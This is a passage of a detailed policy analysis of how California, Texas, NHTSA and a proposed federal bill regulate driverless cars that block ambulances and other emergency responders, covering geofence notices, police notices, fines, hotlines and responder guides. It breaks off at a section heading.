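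California's rule gives a company two minutes to direct its cars away after a dispatcher sends the message. At 25 miles an hour, a robotaxi could travel about 4,400 feet in that time, and it could get from the edge of a zone with a 1,000-foot radius to the center in 27 seconds. The rule therefore works best when a dispatcher sends the message as soon as the 911 call comes in. In the Austin shooting, the Waymo blocked Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first call. If California's rule had applied in Austin and a dispatcher had sent the message within two minutes of that call, Waymo would have had to direct its cars away by the fourth minute.

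The direction does little about a car that is already stuck, like the Waymo that blocked Grant Avenue during the blackout. Officials have no legal right to a reply until July 2028, so a dispatcher may not know whether the message arrived. An agency that wants to start using the system may wait up to 30 business days for the company to provide the information it needs, so one that asked on July 1, 2026 might have waited until mid-August.

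### Notices in place of traffic tickets

Until this summer, police in California had no way to cite a driverless car, because moving violations go on an individual's driving record. The Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a Waymo that made an illegal U-turn in front of officers in San Bruno, who saw no one in the driver's seat.

An officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. The officer leaves it with the registration papers in the car, hands it to an employee at the scene, or sends it to the company's address. The company has 72 hours from receipt to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the incident for priority review because the car seemed dangerous. The memo doesn't define receipt, so it may be unclear when the deadline starts if the officer leaves the notice in an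 empty car.

The DMV therefore hears about violations from the company that committed them. According to the Assembly committee's paper, police don't have to send the department a copy of the notice and have no clear way to check that the company did. A company that withholds a notice can lose its permit, but the DMV would first have to learn that the notice existed. Police could easily close this gap by sending the DMV a copy directly.

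The notice carries no set fine, whereas a human driver pays for a ticket and, after enough violations, loses the licence. The committee found it unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told the Los Angeles Times that the department would review each incident and could restrict or suspend a company's permit if the company failed to correct the problem or kept repeating it. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, one speaker argued that what happens after a notice matters more than whether it is a fine or "just some bookkeeping".

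That argument is partly persuasive. A fine of a few hundred dollars is trivial for Alphabet, while ten notices for the same error could reveal a fault in every car. But the notices work only if the DMV responds to the pattern, and the rules don't say how many would prompt it to act.

Firefighters have written most of San Francisco's reports, but they generally can't issue notices because the law reserves that power for peace officers. A fire crew that meets a stopped robotaxi on a narrow street would have to persuade a police officer to write a notice later. Blocking an ambulance can be a traffic violation, but officers will probably see only a minority of cases.

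### Restrictions, test miles and a new definition of a stuck car

Under the 2018 regulations, the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but could not formally impose anything milder, so in August 2023 it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet. It can now limit how many cars a company runs and the hours, areas, road types and weather in which they operate, or require a test driver on board. A company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

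The rules also require more evidence before a company gets a permit. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company with ordinary-sized cars must test them for at least 50,000 miles on public roads and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Fifty thousand miles is too few to show much about how often the cars block ambulances. At San Francisco's rate of one report per 2.7 million miles, a company would have about a 98 percent chance of finishing the test without blocking a crew. Even at one blockage per 53,000 miles, the chance would be nearly 40 percent.

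Reports from cars already in service should be more useful. Companies must now report each "vehicle immobilization", how long it lasted, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or interfering with an active scene. They must also say whether several of their cars were immobilized at once. According to the Assembly committee, the DMV previously learned of such incidents only through social media and the news.

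But the definition of an immobilization covers only stops in an active lane that end when someone retrieves the car, or when a person at the scene or a remote driver drives it away. A car that stops for ten minutes and then continues by itself doesn't count. More than 96 percent of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout ended with the car continuing by itself, so the new reports would have covered at most about 64 of them. The stop on Nueces Street would count, because an officer drove the car off. The four or five cars at Sixth and Guadalupe probably would not, since they apparently left after Waymo's remote staff intervened.

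### The first five months

Neither the DMV nor the companies appear to have published the number of geofence messages or police notices since July 1, so it is not yet clear how often officials use them or how quickly the companies respond. The Associated Press reported the only publicly known permit restriction, a November freeway ban on Waymo after its cars entered closed lanes. No blocked ambulance has so far led to a restriction. Before the new rules, the DMV had acted against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. A Pony.ai test car had hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021.

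The July 4 gridlock came three days after the duties began, and the new powers were poorly suited to it. The statute defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action, which doesn't easily fit a scheduled fireworks show. By July 17, Mayor Daniel Lurie was asking for statewide standards for major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

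Barmann (2026) reported in *Tuesday Morning Topline* that San Francisco had barred Waymo pickups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina and put much of the Embarcadero off limits for Fleet Week, a naval celebration on the waterfront in October. City transit officials based the restrictions on "lessons learned" from July 4, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. A planned closure gives the company days to change its maps, but it probably also depends on the company's cooperation, since the emergency power doesn't clearly cover planned closures.

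### Penalties for blocking responders for 30 minutes

The California legislature, not the DMV, created the state's new fines for driverless cars that obstruct emergency crews. State Senator Dave Cortese wrote the law, Senate Bill 1246, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. News of it spread in October, when the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) published *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The fines begin on July 1, 2028.

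The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), provides for two civil penalties:

- Up to $10,000 for each commercial driverless car that obstructs or interferes with emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes. The time runs from the moment an official asks the company for a "local incident technician", a person who comes to the scene and can drive or tow the car away.
- Up to $5,000 each time a company fails to send a technician immediately when the law requires it, or fails to warn local authorities about a failure across its fleet.

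A city attorney or county counsel has to sue, a court sets the amount, and the money goes to the city or county that brought the case. The court must consider how serious the interference was and whether it was a repeated problem, and it may consider causes outside the company's control.

The 30-minute threshold excludes almost every known case. The Nueces Street and Dallas blockages lasted under four minutes, and the longest delay at Engine 2's station in 2023 was a little over eight. The most likely exception is the case in which a Waymo stopped an ambulance near Natoma Street during the blackout. City staff phoned the hotline at 5:28 p.m. and at 5:55 were still asking when the field team would arrive. If staff requested a technician in the first call, the company would have had until 5:58 to avoid the larger penalty.

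The smaller penalty could apply more often because the duty to send a technician has no 30-minute allowance. That duty begins as soon as the company learns, even from the car itself, that a vehicle is stuck and needs help on site. Conklin (2026) explains for the League of California Cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, that companies have no legal duty to help at the scene until 2028, which can leave the job to local crews.

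Even the largest penalties would be small for a company of Waymo's size. If all of the roughly 64 cars retrieved after the blackout had blocked responders for more than 30 minutes, the maximum penalty would have been $640,000, or about $1.80 for each ride Waymo provides in California in one week. That assumption certainly overstates what happened. A single $10,000 penalty might not cover a city's legal costs, so cities will probably sue only over mass stoppages or repeated failures. The threat to a permit is much more serious, as the freeway ban shows.

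The new law sets no fine for leaving the hotline unanswered, ignoring a geofence notice, or failing to keep the records it requires. The hotline and geofence duties are in a different chapter of the code, and the DMV enforces them through permits.

SB 1246 fixes some weaknesses in the earlier rules. If a vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, like Zoox's pod, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off. The DMV must not allow a company to deploy such a vehicle if it doesn't comply. Companies must also send the DMV quarterly records of obstructions and technicians' response times, and the DMV must publish summaries by company. Because obstructions are a separate category from immobilizations, the figures may include cars that eventually drove off by themselves.

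### How the bill changed

The Service Employees International Union's California branch sponsored SB 1246. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, groups representing first responders supported the bill and driverless car companies opposed it. The companies objected mainly to the burden it would impose, and this complaint was justified for early drafts. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticized requirements for one remote worker for every three vehicles and for technicians to respond within ten minutes regardless of traffic or location.

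A fixed staffing ratio would have been very expensive. Waymo, which had 3,000 vehicles in February, would have needed 1,000 remote workers on duty instead of about 70, and most would have had nothing to do on a normal day. Amendments described in a California Legislature analysis loosened the ratio to one worker for every five vehicles and the arrival time to 20 minutes in 90 percent of cases, but the final law includes neither.

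Instead, companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they identify in their planning, and enough staff to respond immediately. This is a more sensible target than a ratio, but a company that underestimates the next blackout will also underestimate the capacity it needs. The staffing requirement doesn't apply during wider failures of the phone network, which a major earthquake could well cause. The DMV has until July 2028 to write guidelines on how quickly technicians should arrive, taking into account location, traffic and fleet size.

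The legislature also compromised on overseas staff. The law's opening findings call for everyone who gives remote input to a car to be in the United States, but the binding section requires this only of remote drivers. Remote assistants can work abroad, so Waymo would not have to move its workers in the Philippines.

### Texas

Texas used to let companies run driverless cars without applying to the state first, provided the vehicles could obey traffic law and met requirements such as insurance. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get authorization from the Texas DMV before they carry passengers or goods commercially with nobody at the wheel. The requirement took effect on May 28, 2026, the day of the Dallas explosion. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the rules to robotaxis that had blocked first responders, but lawmakers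 had passed the bill months before the Austin shooting.

The application rests mostly on the company's own statements. The company must declare that its cars are insured, carry a recording device, meet federal standards and can follow Texas traffic law. The cars must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system (ADS) fails, but a car can do this while blocking an ambulance.

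The company must also give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan that tells police, firefighters and ambulance crews how to reach the company's support staff, how to tell whether a car is driving itself and how to remove it from the road. Waymo already had most of these instructions in place in Austin, so the requirement would probably have changed little on the night of the shooting. It could help more in places like Dallas, where officials were still working out their procedures in March.

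The Texas DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization of a company whose cars are unsafe and endanger the public. Revocation could end a company's business in the state, a stronger sanction than any of California's fines. But the standard is hard to apply to a three-minute blockage that harmed nobody, and the statute has no lesser penalty for a company that is slow to answer an officer's call. It also sets no deadline for obeying a geofence notice.

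The Texas approach costs companies less and leaves them free to find better ways of working with crews. California's approach sets specific requirements that dispatchers can insist on and regulators can check. Both states rely heavily on what companies report about themselves, and neither has published enough data to compare the results.

### What is left to the cities

California's cities have gained some influence over robotaxis but don't control them. Their dispatchers can send geofence messages, their police can write notices, and from 2028 their lawyers can sue. In July 2026, a San Francisco supervisor began pushing for local fines on companies that impede emergency crews, ABC7 San Francisco reported. SB 1246 preserves a city's "other enforcement authorities" but doesn't specify whether those include such fines. San Diego's council also asked for more safeguards in September (Trevellyan,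 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

One reasonable argument for leaving the main decisions to the state is that a robotaxi may cross several city boundaries in one trip, and companies and neighboring fire departments would find it hard to follow different rules in each city. That is a good reason for one set of driving rules, but a weaker reason to deny cities the records of what happened on their own streets or a quick way to get a dangerous car removed.

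Texas cities have even less power. Austin can request exclusion zones, but state law bars it from requiring them. If a company draws a smaller zone than requested or draws it late, as city officials say Waymo did after the shooting, Austin can complain to the Texas DMV, which would then have to decide whether the lapse endangered the public.

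## NHTSA's July 2026 demand to the industry

NHTSA discussed driverless cars and emergency crews for more than seven months before it demanded a fix. In November 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout, it ran a workshop where one of nine roundtables covered "emergency responder interactions". NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a second public meeting on March 10, nine days after the Austin shooting. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison held a discussion there with the chief executives of Aurora, Waymo and Zoox. Staff then collected views on the safety of cars already on the road, on regulations that hold the industry back, and on how to get more driverless vehicles into commercial service.

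These subjects match the three principles of the federal automated vehicle policy that the Transportation Department announced in April 2025. Two of them concern putting more of these vehicles on the road. Morrison has pursued those two aims alongside the third, safety, including in July 2026.

### The letter of July 8

On July 8, Morrison signed a two-page letter to "Driverless Automated Driving System Developers" (NHTSA, 2026). He wrote that over several months the agency had identified a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognize "flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire, and traffic cones". He called a car that could not deal safely with first responders "a danger to the general public".

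Publicly known cases support most of this list, but Morrison gave no dates, places or totals. A "pattern" also doesn't necessarily mean that the cars were getting worse. Waymo's service was expanding quickly at the time, so incidents could have increased while the rate per mile stayed the same.

A pattern matters legally. In 1975, in a case about cracked wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. The government doesn't have to prove what caused them. Morrison didn't use the word "defect", but came close to both parts of that test by asserting a pattern and denying that emergency scenes are "rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

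The industry uses "edge case" for a situation so unusual that engineers could not reasonably have prepared for it. Waymo relied on a similar idea when it called the blackout "a novel challenge." According to Live in the Future, a Waymo spokesperson responding to Morrison's letter said that the company's cars meet active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California. The figure may show that the cars usually cope, but it also means that ordinary emergencies are too common to be edge cases.

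Morrison's other technical phrase, "functional insufficiency", comes from an international standard for automated driving, ISO 21448. The standard covers hazards in a system where nothing has broken. It recognizes two kinds:

- The specification is inadequate, so the car does what its designers intended and the result is still unsafe. A robotaxi that stops in a narrow street to wait for remote help, with an ambulance behind it, is an example.
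- The performance is inadequate, so the car cannot do what its designers intended. The Zoox pods that could not reliably detect smoke are an example.

A company cannot answer a claim of "functional insufficiency" by saying that its car worked as designed, but the term has no defined consequence in American law. By contrast, a manufacturer that decides its cars have a safety defect must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and then provide a remedy.

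### What Morrison left out

Morrison named no company. Axios considered Waymo the unmistakable target, and Waymo was certainly the main one, since its cars appear in nearly all the recent cases. Zoox may also have been a target, because Morrison's list included smoke and Zoox had recalled its entire fleet over smoke the day before. Waymo declined to comment to Axios.

Morrison's letter also contains no performance standard, such as a time limit for clearing the way, a minimum distance from a fire, or an acceptable failure rate. A company could therefore present almost any improvement as a solution, and the agency would have no stated basis for rejecting it.

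Morrison did not specify a penalty. He mentioned the fines and jail terms that human drivers can face, and warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement authority against developers that "do not address significant safety concerns". In *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, Fischer (2026) calls the letter "a call to action rather than a binding rule".

Morrison promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions, but set no date for the cars to improve. Some reports, including TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, gave the end of July as the deadline for the fix itself.

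The most serious omission may be that Morrison asked for no data. When NHTSA investigated Waymo over school buses, it sent detailed written questions with a deadline, and a company that ignores such questions can face civil penalties. In July the agency could have asked every operator how often its cars had blocked an emergency vehicle, for how long, and how quickly staff had responded. The companies' logs hold most of this information, which would have replaced the rough estimates now in use.

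### What NHTSA can already do

NHTSA's strongest general power is over defects. Its investigators open a preliminary evaluation, demand documents, and may begin a longer engineering analysis. If they find a defect, they ask the manufacturer to recall the vehicles. A manufacturer that refuses can face a public meeting, a formal order and then a court case, in which the government must prove the defect. This seldom happens, because companies usually recall their cars first.

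The agency can also order companies to report to it, as it did with its Standing General Order on crashes. NHTSA's July notice lists reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025, and 787 involving driver-assistance systems. By July 2026, follow-up on such reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Companies can face penalties for violating the order. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million after its reports on the October 2023 crash omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

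| Power | What it has done | How well it reaches a blocked ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Defect investigation and recall | Recalls over school buses, construction zones and hand signals | Weakly, unless the car also creates a risk of a crash |
| Reporting order | Crash reports within set deadlines | Not at present, though the agency could try to add obstructions |
| Exemption terms | Conditions on Zoox's pods | Well, but only for vehicles that need an exemption |
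| Safety standard | None yet for driving behaviour | Potentially well, in several years |

Extending the reporting order to cover obstructions would be the quickest improvement, and the extra work would be modest. If crews report one in ten blockages, San Francisco's records imply about 15 a week. At that rate, NHTSA would have received about 430 obstruction reports over the period in which it received those 517. The agency could add obstructions to the regulation it is already drafting to make the crash order permanent. But its recent changes have mostly narrowed reporting, and its 2025 amendment removed some types of crash that had seldom led to any follow-up.

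A law lets NHTSA exempt a limited number of vehicles from its safety standards "on terms" it considers appropriate. The agency used to attach few conditions, and those stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle. It now issues "operational authorizations", which it can widen or tighten as the technology changes. An authorization could require a company to answer police within 30 seconds. But Waymo's cars don't need this kind of exemption because they have steering wheels and pedals, so NHTSA has the most control over a company with about a hundred vehicles and much less over Waymo, which has more than 4,000.

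### Why a blocked ambulance is hard to call a defect

The 1966 law behind these powers defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. This definition covers a robotaxi that drives through police tape, because it might hit someone, but it may not cover one that blocks an ambulance without causing an accident.

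The definition would also produce odd distinctions. A lawyer could argue that delaying an ambulance on its way to a car crash increased the risk of death in an accident. That argument would fail if the patient were having a heart attack at home, even though each minute of delay would probably harm that patient more.

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilized in traffic. It treated a stranded car mainly as a hazard that other drivers might hit or swerve around, and delays to emergency vehicles as a secondary risk. Cruise eventually recalled its cars over the braking and NHTSA closed the case, so no company or court has had to address the theory that a stopped car is defective because it obstructs other vehicles.

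A judge might accept this theory, because a car stopped across a street at night does create some risk of a crash. The harder problem is that much of the failure lies outside the car. During the blackout, Waymo's cars waited for remote staff who had too many requests to handle, while dispatchers waited on a hotline. A recall can require better software, but a shortage of people answering phones is hard to describe as a defect in a motor vehicle.

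Federal policy has also traditionally left this area to the states. Mondaq's *The Trump Administration's Automated Vehicles Guidance Hits the Gas Pedal on Innovation* quotes the 2017 federal guidance, which left states in charge of "regulating the human driver" and of most other rules on how vehicles are operated. In a robotaxi, the driver is software that is part of the vehicle, so NHTSA can reasonably claim authority over how it drives, but states can reasonably argue that yielding to an ambulance is a traffic rule like any other.

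Federal law has no equivalent of a traffic ticket. NHTSA can fine a company for failing to recall a defective car or for withholding a report, but not simply because one of its cars blocked a fire engine. The agency therefore cannot impose the penalty Morrison described in his comparison with human drivers. State and local authorities come closer to having that power.

### The July 30 package

Three weeks after the letter, NHTSA announced five measures to speed up the deployment of driverless vehicles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists them, and three are relevant to emergency crews.

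The first is new guidance for developers, the first major update since 2017. It will cover emergency responder interactions, remote assistance, safety management and behaviour after a crash. Under *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, NHTSA will release draft chapters one at a time, take comments for a year, and then combine them into a final document. A final version is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

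Guidance isn't binding, but it can affect enforcement. *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, suggests that guidance could indicate what the agency considers an unreasonable risk, and so inform its decisions about whom to investigate. If the chapter on emergency responders said that a car should clear a lane within one minute of a responder's request, a company whose cars regularly took four would find it harder to argue that its performance was reasonable. A chapter that only advised companies to "consider" responders' needs would add little to the letter. The 2017 guidance strongly encouraged states not to turn its advice into law. Repeating that request in the new guidance would discourage the governments best placed to enforce it.

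The second measure supports a national performance standard for automated driving, which NHTSA began writing in March. The agency will fund a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of SAE to gather data for the standard. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reproduces an interview in which Morrison said he aimed to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. To meet that goal, NHTSA would have to write the rule before the partnership ends in the middle of that year.

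NHTSA acknowledged in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) that its regulatory notices had focused more on vehicle design than on how the driving systems performed.

Filling the gap is difficult because a federal safety standard has to be practicable and objective. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. A brake standard can provide that certainty because it requires a car to stop from a given speed within a given distance. The closest equivalent for emergencies would be a track test with a parked fire engine, a line of cones and a person in a reflective vest holding up a hand. But if real situations combined four kinds of emergency vehicle, three lighting conditions, five road layouts and four kinds of signal, there would be 240 combinations. A test with ten of them would cover about 4 percent, and companies could tune their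 cars to pass those ten.

A standard for getting the car out of the way would be easier to write. A test could measure how many seconds pass between a responder's instruction and a clear lane, or check that a firefighter can move the car without a phone call. These are physical functions that would help even when the software had misread the situation. They would also help if NHTSA adopts its June proposal to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. That change makes sense for passengers, but officers in Austin and Dallas cleared the street by getting in and driving, which they might not be able to do without a brake pedal.

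Morrison doesn't want crews to depend on that method. He said in the interview that crews on their way to an emergency don't bring "extra people to drive the vehicle off". Waymo has trained responders to deal with its cars, partly through an online course it created with GHSA, the state highway safety association, for police, firefighters, ambulance crews and tow-truck operators. Training speeds up the response to a stuck car, but a firefighter still has to deal with it.

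The third measure was an exemption that lets Zoox build and commercially deploy up to 2,500 pods a year for two years, enough for a fleet slightly larger than Waymo's is now. NHTSA excused the pods from parts of eight standards, covering features such as windshield wipers, mirrors and brakes, on the legal ground that a pod is at least as safe overall as a vehicle that complies. A pod could easily meet that test even if it sometimes blocked ambulances.

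The conditions therefore matter more than the waivers. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and Morrison said NHTSA could withdraw the exemption, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis* (2026), a Reuters story published by Aletihad. For one company, the reporting requirement closes part of the gap left by the crash-reporting order, because Zoox should now have to tell the federal government when a pod stops in front of a fire engine without touching it. The requirement's value will depend on how Zoox and NHTSA define an inappropriate stop. If they count only stops that break a traffic rule, Zoox might not have to report a pod waiting for remote help in a narrow street.

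Zoox supported its application with its first-responder training, an emergency response guide and a rescue sheet, according to the official record of the grant (NHTSA, 2026). The company filed them in January, about five months before one of its pods reportedly drove into a fire scene. Good instructions for firefighters could not have prevented that, because the pod did not detect the smoke.

NHTSA's approval of a larger Zoox fleet, three weeks after the company recalled all its vehicles, looks inconsistent with the letter. The best defence is that the exemption gives NHTSA continuing control over Zoox's operations, including the power to stop their growth. That defence holds only if the agency is willing to tighten the terms when the reports are bad.

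### What has happened since

Claims Journal reported in mid-July that NHTSA planned to meet with the developers "in the coming weeks", but the agency does not appear to have published any account of the meetings, including who attended or what the companies promised. Fire chiefs and city officials therefore have no way to check whether the companies have kept any specific commitments they made.

When Morrison wrote, NHTSA had not opened an investigation into interference with first responders, according to Axios. None appears to have been opened since. The agency's main public actions against Waymo since then have been through the ordinary defect process. In November it opened its query into whether the school-bus repair had worked. The same month, Waymo filed a second recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes, after a June recall failed to stop them, and a separate recall over hand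 signals. The hand-signal recall is the closest to Morrison's complaint, but it followed a collision and concerns cars that leave when an officer has told them to wait. No federal recall has addressed Waymo cars that fail to move out of an ambulance's way.

Cities have meanwhile tried to influence the new policy. In September, the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) sent the agency recommendations titled *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). The full title also mentions first responders.

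The Transportation Department has asked Congress for more authority. Fischer quotes a July 22 letter in which Secretary Sean Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. A safety management system is a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks, so it could cover the hotlines and remote staff that are hard to address through a vehicle recall. By the end of July, Representative Kevin Mullin had introduced a bill with the deadlines and civil penalties that Morrison's letter lacked. His press release presented the bill as building on that letter.

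## The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, clause by clause

Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, now H.R. 10033, would turn part of NHTSA's July demand into legal duties. Mullin, a Democrat who represents parts of San Francisco and San Mateo County, announced it on July 28, 2026. It has one section of duties and one of definitions. The copy his office posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, leaves the bill number blank, so the version the House received may differ slightly. PRIA's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, names the NHTSA administrator where the posted copy names the Secretary of Transportation. This makes little practical difference because the Secretary already delegates vehicle safety to NHTSA.

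### Who has to comply

The bill applies to any company that makes, sells, imports or operates a vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS) at Levels 3 to 5, whether or not a safety driver is on board. It covers robotaxis, driverless trucks, test cars and private cars with Level 3 systems. It excludes Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, although a Level 2 car that hits a parked fire engine does more direct harm than a robotaxi that stops in front of one.

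The bill's hotline requirement is an odd fit for Level 3 cars, because a person sits at the wheel and an officer can ask them to move the car. The manufacturer would still have to run a hotline through which responders can coordinate with "remote human personnel", defined as people outside the car who can move, direct or immobilize it. Read literally, this would require carmakers to have staff who could remotely stop a customer's own car. Many owners would object to that, and it would rarely help a fire crew.

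Other duties make sense at Level 3, because firefighters cutting a driver out of a wreck need to know whether the system is still active and might move the car. Mullin could keep the document requirement for every covered vehicle and limit the hotline requirement to those that can run with nobody at the wheel.

When two companies' duties overlap, as when one builds the cars and another runs the service, only one has to carry them out, but both remain responsible for making sure that happens. It is not clear which company NHTSA would fine if the hotline failed.

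### Guides, rescue sheets and notice to cities

Each company would submit an emergency response guide and a shorter rescue sheet to the Department of Transportation in a uniform format. NHTSA already requires both documents for electric vehicles, under a rule from December 2024. The format comes from an international standard, ISO 17840, and the Code of Federal Regulations specifies content such as battery fires, leaking fluids and how to free the occupants. Mullin's bill borrows that format and adds what crews need to know when a car has no driver:

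- how to reach the company and its remote staff during a collision, a stoppage, a natural disaster, an evacuation, a major civic event or a power failure
- how to move, disable, immobilize and tow the car
- how to tell whether the ADS is switched on
- how to get occupants out, and how to talk to them from outside
- how to send a geofence notice
- how to preserve and recover the car's data and video after a collision or stoppage

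Before running its cars in an area, a company would have to notify every police, fire and ambulance agency, emergency manager and transport authority there. It would give each a contact and both documents, or arrange for a state or local government to distribute them. When a guide changed materially, the agencies would receive the new version within five days of its submission to the department.

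This clause would help most in cities that are new to robotaxis. In Dallas, officials were still working out their procedures after Waymo opened its service. Under the clause, the county constables would have received the company's instructions before the first ride.

Responders could receive a guide without learning it, because the bill does not require anyone to train them. Mullin's press release, *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, 2026), says companies give responders too little information and training. California does require companies to train police and firefighters on any manual override. The bill also provides no money for departments that need to train their own crews, a problem Mullin told reporters he recognized, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026).

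The department would put every guide and rescue sheet on a searchable public website, designed for phones, within ten days of receiving it. A volunteer firefighter at the scene of a driverless truck crash on a rural highway could then look up the guide, but thieves could use the site too. The guides must explain how to move and disable the cars, and the bill lets neither the companies nor the department withhold anything, so it would be unsafe to include a shared override code. The department could have companies publish the procedure and send any codes to agencies separately, but the bill should explicitly allow that.

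The deadlines for the documents appear to contain a drafting error. Companies already on the road get 180 days to submit their guides to the department, but no grace period for sending them to local agencies, which they must do "prior to" operating. Waymo would either be in breach in every city it serves on the first day or, if a court read the clause as covering only new launches, would not have to send those cities anything until a guide changed.

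The second error concerns software. A company must normally submit an updated guide 30 days before making a change that affects what the guide covers. The bill makes an exception for changes that "pose an unreasonable risk" to safety, which the company may report as soon as practicable. Mullin's drafters presumably meant changes that remove such a risk. Under the current wording, a company that found a dangerous fault in the way responders unlock its cars might have to wait a month before installing the fix.

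### The hotline

Within 90 days of enactment, every company would have to run a 24-hour phone line for emergency responders and respond to callers within 30 seconds. Police, firefighters, paramedics, and tow and road crews could all use it.

The San Francisco blackout suggests that a large company could do this cheaply. Between 3 and 8 p.m. that day, dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo, mostly on hold. Even if they had been talking the whole time, the calls would have kept one dedicated employee busy for about half of the five hours. Two employees could have handled the calls comfortably unless many came at once. A start-up with a few test cars would face a heavier burden for its size, because staffing one phone around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees.

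The bill requires a company to "respond" within 30 seconds, but it doesn't require a person to do so or limit how long the caller then waits. *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), from the San Francisco advocacy group GrowSF, describes the hotline as "live". That is probably what Mullin intended, but a company could argue that a recorded greeting is a response. California's law closes this loophole by requiring a person to answer.

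### Geofence notices and emergency orders

A geofence notice under the bill would keep driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours. The issuer could cancel it early or renew it. Starting 180 days after enactment, companies would have to comply within two minutes after a notice is issued, or through a process NHTSA sets by rule. A car already inside the area could keep driving only to leave.

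This is stricter than California's version in two ways. The time limit starts when an official issues the notice, not when the company receives it. And the cars have to comply, whereas in California the company only has to direct them to leave or avoid the area. The Waymo that blocked Grant Avenue during the blackout would probably have put the company in breach, since it was neither avoiding nor leaving the area.

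Starting the deadline when a notice is issued could also be unfair. If a dispatcher sent the notice to an outdated email address, the company would be in breach before it knew the notice existed. NHTSA's rule could require an automatic acknowledgement, which would fix this by letting the dispatcher know within seconds whether the message had arrived.

The bill lets any "first responder" issue these notices. It uses the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2024), which covers people with specialized training, such as police officers, paramedics and firefighters. Well over a million Americans fit that description, and any one of them could apparently close an area without asking a supervisor. Any federal, state, tribal or local agency could also close one. The bill doesn't limit the size of the area, and the reason can be an emergency, a disaster or any "other safety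 hazard".

Such broad authority helps in the first minutes of an emergency. A firefighter who smells gas shouldn't have to find a battalion chief before keeping robotaxis off the block. But the same authority would let a city council that dislikes robotaxis shut them out of downtown. A year-long ban would take about 122 consecutive notices, and the council could renew each one by determining that the cars still posed a hazard there. The bill gives companies no appeal, creates no public record of notices and sets no penalty for a false one. It also doesn't require companies to check who sent a notice, so an impostor could clear a district of robotaxis.

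One remedy would be to let any responder close a small area for about an hour, and to require the agency's approval for anything larger or longer. NHTSA might be able to do this in its rule, because the clause calling for the rule refers to notices from an "agency" and doesn't mention individual responders. But the definition does mention them, so a company and a police officer could disagree about whether the officer's own notice was valid.

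A geofence notice could also keep out vehicles that could help. In a wildfire evacuation, several hundred robotaxis could carry out people who have no car, but the notice would bar them from entering the area. The rule could let an official exempt evacuation trips.

A separate clause would require driverless cars to obey "emergency orders with which a human driver would need to comply", but the bill doesn't define "emergency orders". If the term includes an officer's hand signals, this is the most important clause in the bill, because ignoring any such signal would be a federal violation. The clause adds little if the term covers only formal orders such as evacuations and curfews. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the bill elsewhere groups emergency orders with geofence notices as things that companies "receive and respond to". Adding the words "including directions given at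 the scene" would make it clear that hand signals count.

The geofence clause also creates a problem for carmakers. The ban on operating a car in breach of a notice applies only when no human driver is present, but the ban on selling or importing one applies either way. The manufacturer of a private Level 3 car might therefore have to show that the car complies with every notice, even though its owner could switch the system off and drive into the geofenced area manually.

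### The national standard and its timetable

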